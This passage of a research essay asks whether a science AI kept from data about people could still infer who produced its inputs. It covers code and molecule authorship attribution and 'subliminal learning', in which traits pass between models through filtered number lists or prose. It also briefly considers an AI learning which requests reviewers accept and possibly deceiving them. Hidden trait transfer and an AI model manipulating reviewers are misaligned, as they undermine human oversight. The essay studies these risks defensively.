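An AI that starts from templates or past protocols reads code written by people, who have recognisable habits in how they name things, lay out code and break up a problem. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, gave general-purpose language models a single sample of each author's code from public repositories. The best model identified the right author up to 65 per cent of the time among 500 C++ programmers and 68.7 per cent among 686 Java programmers. Random guessing would succeed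 about 0.2 per cent of the time.

Results are much worse for short, constrained programs. Yemets and Horváth (2026), in *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*, trained a code model to recognise authors and tested it on tasks it hadn't seen those authors solve:

| Programs | Authors | Correct author | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest entries, very active contestants | 1,000 | 70.7% | 0.10% |
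| Contest entries, ten per contestant | 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.10% |
| Coursework, set tasks | 690 | 0.2% | 0.14% |
| Coursework, students' own projects | 812 | 0.06% | 0.12% |

The students were beginners who had few submissions each and often worked from the same examples and templates. More material per student helped little. In related tests, increasing the number of files per student from 5 to 15 raised accuracy only from 4.3 to 7.8 per cent, while increasing the number of programs per contestant from 5 to 13 raised it from 53.5 to 93.7 per cent.

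Laboratory protocols resemble the coursework more than the contest entries because they are short, often start from a shared template, and may allow only one sensible way to write a step. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (Dipongkor, Yao and Moran, 2025) found that snippets of fewer than 200 tokens carry too little style to attribute reliably. An Autoprotocol order to seal and incubate a plate is roughly that short, and the format dictates most of it. But a research group may have only ten people who write protocols, and ten authors are far easier to tell apart than 690.

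An automatic formatter removes differences in layout, such as indentation, but leaves names and the choice and order of steps. More thorough rewriting can remove much more. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019) describes an automatic rewriting method, designed to defeat attribution, that reduced the accuracy of two attribution systems from over 88 per cent to 1 per cent. The method may work less well against newer models, since Dipongkor and colleagues found most of the language models they tested harder to fool than an older neural network.

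A gateway that extracts the option values from a protocol and builds a new command from them removes more than a formatter does, because it discards the author's code. But it keeps the author's scientific choices, which can also be distinctive.

### The chemist behind a molecule

Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, tested whether software could identify who had made a molecule from its structure alone. They used ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their measured effects, and linked each molecule to everyone who wrote the paper reporting it. They kept 1,815 prolific authors, most of whom presumably lead a laboratory. A simple classifier received only a list of each molecule's chemical features. To stop it from succeeding by recognising near-copies, they tested it on molecules with different core structures from those it had trained on.

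The classifier's top prediction was one of the paper's authors 27 per cent of the time, and its top five predictions included one 60 per cent of the time. Guessing from how often each author appears would give 0.03 and 0.15 per cent. Laboratories evidently return to the same structures, reactions and targets.

Blevins and Quigley then tried to predict whether a molecule would act on a given protein. One model received the protein's identity and the classifier's guesses about the molecule's author, but not the molecule itself. It scored 0.652 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that received the molecular structure scored 0.656. Knowing who probably made a molecule, and so what they were probably trying to do, was almost as useful as knowing its structure. This shows that models can use clues about authorship to predict activity, but doesn't prove that ordinary models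 do so.

The result suggests a problem with training a science AI only on molecules. Published molecules reflect what chemists wanted, so an AI rewarded for predicting their effects may also learn the chemists' purposes. Using randomly generated molecules with simulated effects would avoid much of this, but it would also leave out the chemists' good ideas.

Technicians mostly affect instrument readings by accident, whereas chemists choose molecules on purpose. Data like Ginkgo's would allow a direct test of readings, as a cheaper but less controlled version of the technician swap. Researchers could train a classifier on the yields from some batches of lysate, then test whether it can identify which of the eight people who made lysate prepared the other batches. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time if each person had made the same number of batches. As in the swap, each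 person's batches would have to be spread over time.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Lists of numbers can carry a trait that has nothing to do with their subject, as Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025. They called the effect subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
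2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains something other than numbers.
4. The researchers train a student, which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student model often names the animal that the teacher model favours. In one test, Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats. The students named the cat 87 per cent of the time when training adjusted only a very small add-on to the model, and 3 per cent of the time when it adjusted all the weights.

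The effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one student that named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers when its prompt began with the same standard sentences as in training, but in 12.9 per cent without them, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. They concluded that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a method that trains small add-ons to a model. Feng and colleagues dispute this, because students trained on all their weights also acquire the preference if they get enough data.

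The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. A network uses the same weights for many purposes, so a teacher with a preference for owls also generates slightly different numbers. When a copy of the original model learns to imitate those numbers, its weights move in roughly the same direction as the teacher's, and it picks up the preference for owls too. In a network with different weights, imitating the same numbers would generally change other behaviors.

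Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much has to be shared. They trained thousands of small students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and counted how many gave that animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
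|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

So transfer can happen without a shared starting model, but the effect is usually slight. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models, the family in the first three rows, also came after such long training that the students got worse at ordinary language. Other experiments found no transfer between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named the cat 1.2 per cent of the time, against 2.0 per cent before training. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model's skill at counting letters passed to a copy of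 it through answers to unrelated questions. A student from another family scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control.

These experiments are a poor match for ordinary instrument readings, because neither a plate reader nor the technician who loads it shares network weights with the AI. Readings can still show that one technician pipettes less than another, but this is ordinary leakage, and it leaves a measurable difference in the chemistry.

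A fixed program that copies readings into a file has no preferences to pass on, so the experiments are more relevant where a laboratory puts a second AI between the instruments and the science AI, as OpenAI did with Maria. If both AIs were built from the same base model, and developers later trained the science AI on the second AI's output, a trait could pass through numbers that look purely technical. Scrambling the numbers might not prevent this. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random draws that matched only how often each number appeared, and 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in the Pythia models they tested.

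Prose from a second AI is a larger risk than numbers. Feng and colleagues describe a related effect called phantom transfer. A teacher model answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to hint at the teacher's preference. The preference can still pass to another model, even one from a different family. Follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in the text, which people and language models could often spot by reading the data.

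The shared-model condition gives some reassurance about an AI built to have little knowledge of people. A system trained from scratch on molecules would share little with a language model that summarises its results, so it should pick up little about people this way. A system that began as a copy of that language model could pick up more, but it would have had knowledge of people from the start.

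### Readers that know nothing about people

Most of these experiments test what a model trained on a broad range of text can recover. GPT-4 could link the hook turn to Melbourne because its training data included text about the city. A model trained only on chemistry would have no basis for making that link. Lermen and colleagues' agent needed web access as well as its training. The students in the subliminal experiments had already learned what a cat was, and training on the numbers changed only how much they favoured cats. In another of Tang and colleagues' tests, where students learned from the teacher's word probabilities, students taken from very early in their training acquired almost nothing, even from teachers with a strong preference. Those students had learned little about any subject, so the test can't isolate the effect of knowledge about people.

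Two of the models learned to tell people apart without prior knowledge of what a person is. Blevins and Quigley's classifier was given only chemical features. Yemets and Horváth also trained a network from scratch on the characters of programs. It identified the right author for 94.8 per cent of programs by 100 contestants and 17.6 per cent of programs by 100 students. Guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time.

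Both readers were trained on examples labelled with the right author, which a science AI might not have. Without labels, a system could at best notice that its data fall into groups. It might find eight kinds of lysate and never connect them with eight people. Generated identifiers help here only if they change too often to act as labels themselves.

An AI may also be able to do some of the harm without knowing what a person is. Blevins and Quigley's second model used authors to predict chemistry, although it represented each author only as a column of numbers. An AI could similarly learn which requests a laboratory tends to accept, as GPT-5 might have done from the reagent list, without any idea that somebody is reading them. This would be a crude human model learned only from acceptances and refusals, and deleting names from the records would not prevent it. Persuading or deceiving a particular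 reviewer would require much more knowledge of people, so the missing background should be a real obstacle to that.

None of these experiments gives filtered messages to a model that has neither labels nor prior information about people. A suitable experiment would filter the records of a few hundred runs by several technicians and show them to two models, one trained on general text and the other only on chemistry and simulated experiments. The researchers could ask the general model to identify pairs of runs carried out by the same technician. The chemistry model couldn't answer in English, so they would have to check whether its internal representations of runs by one technician are closer together than those of runs by different technicians.
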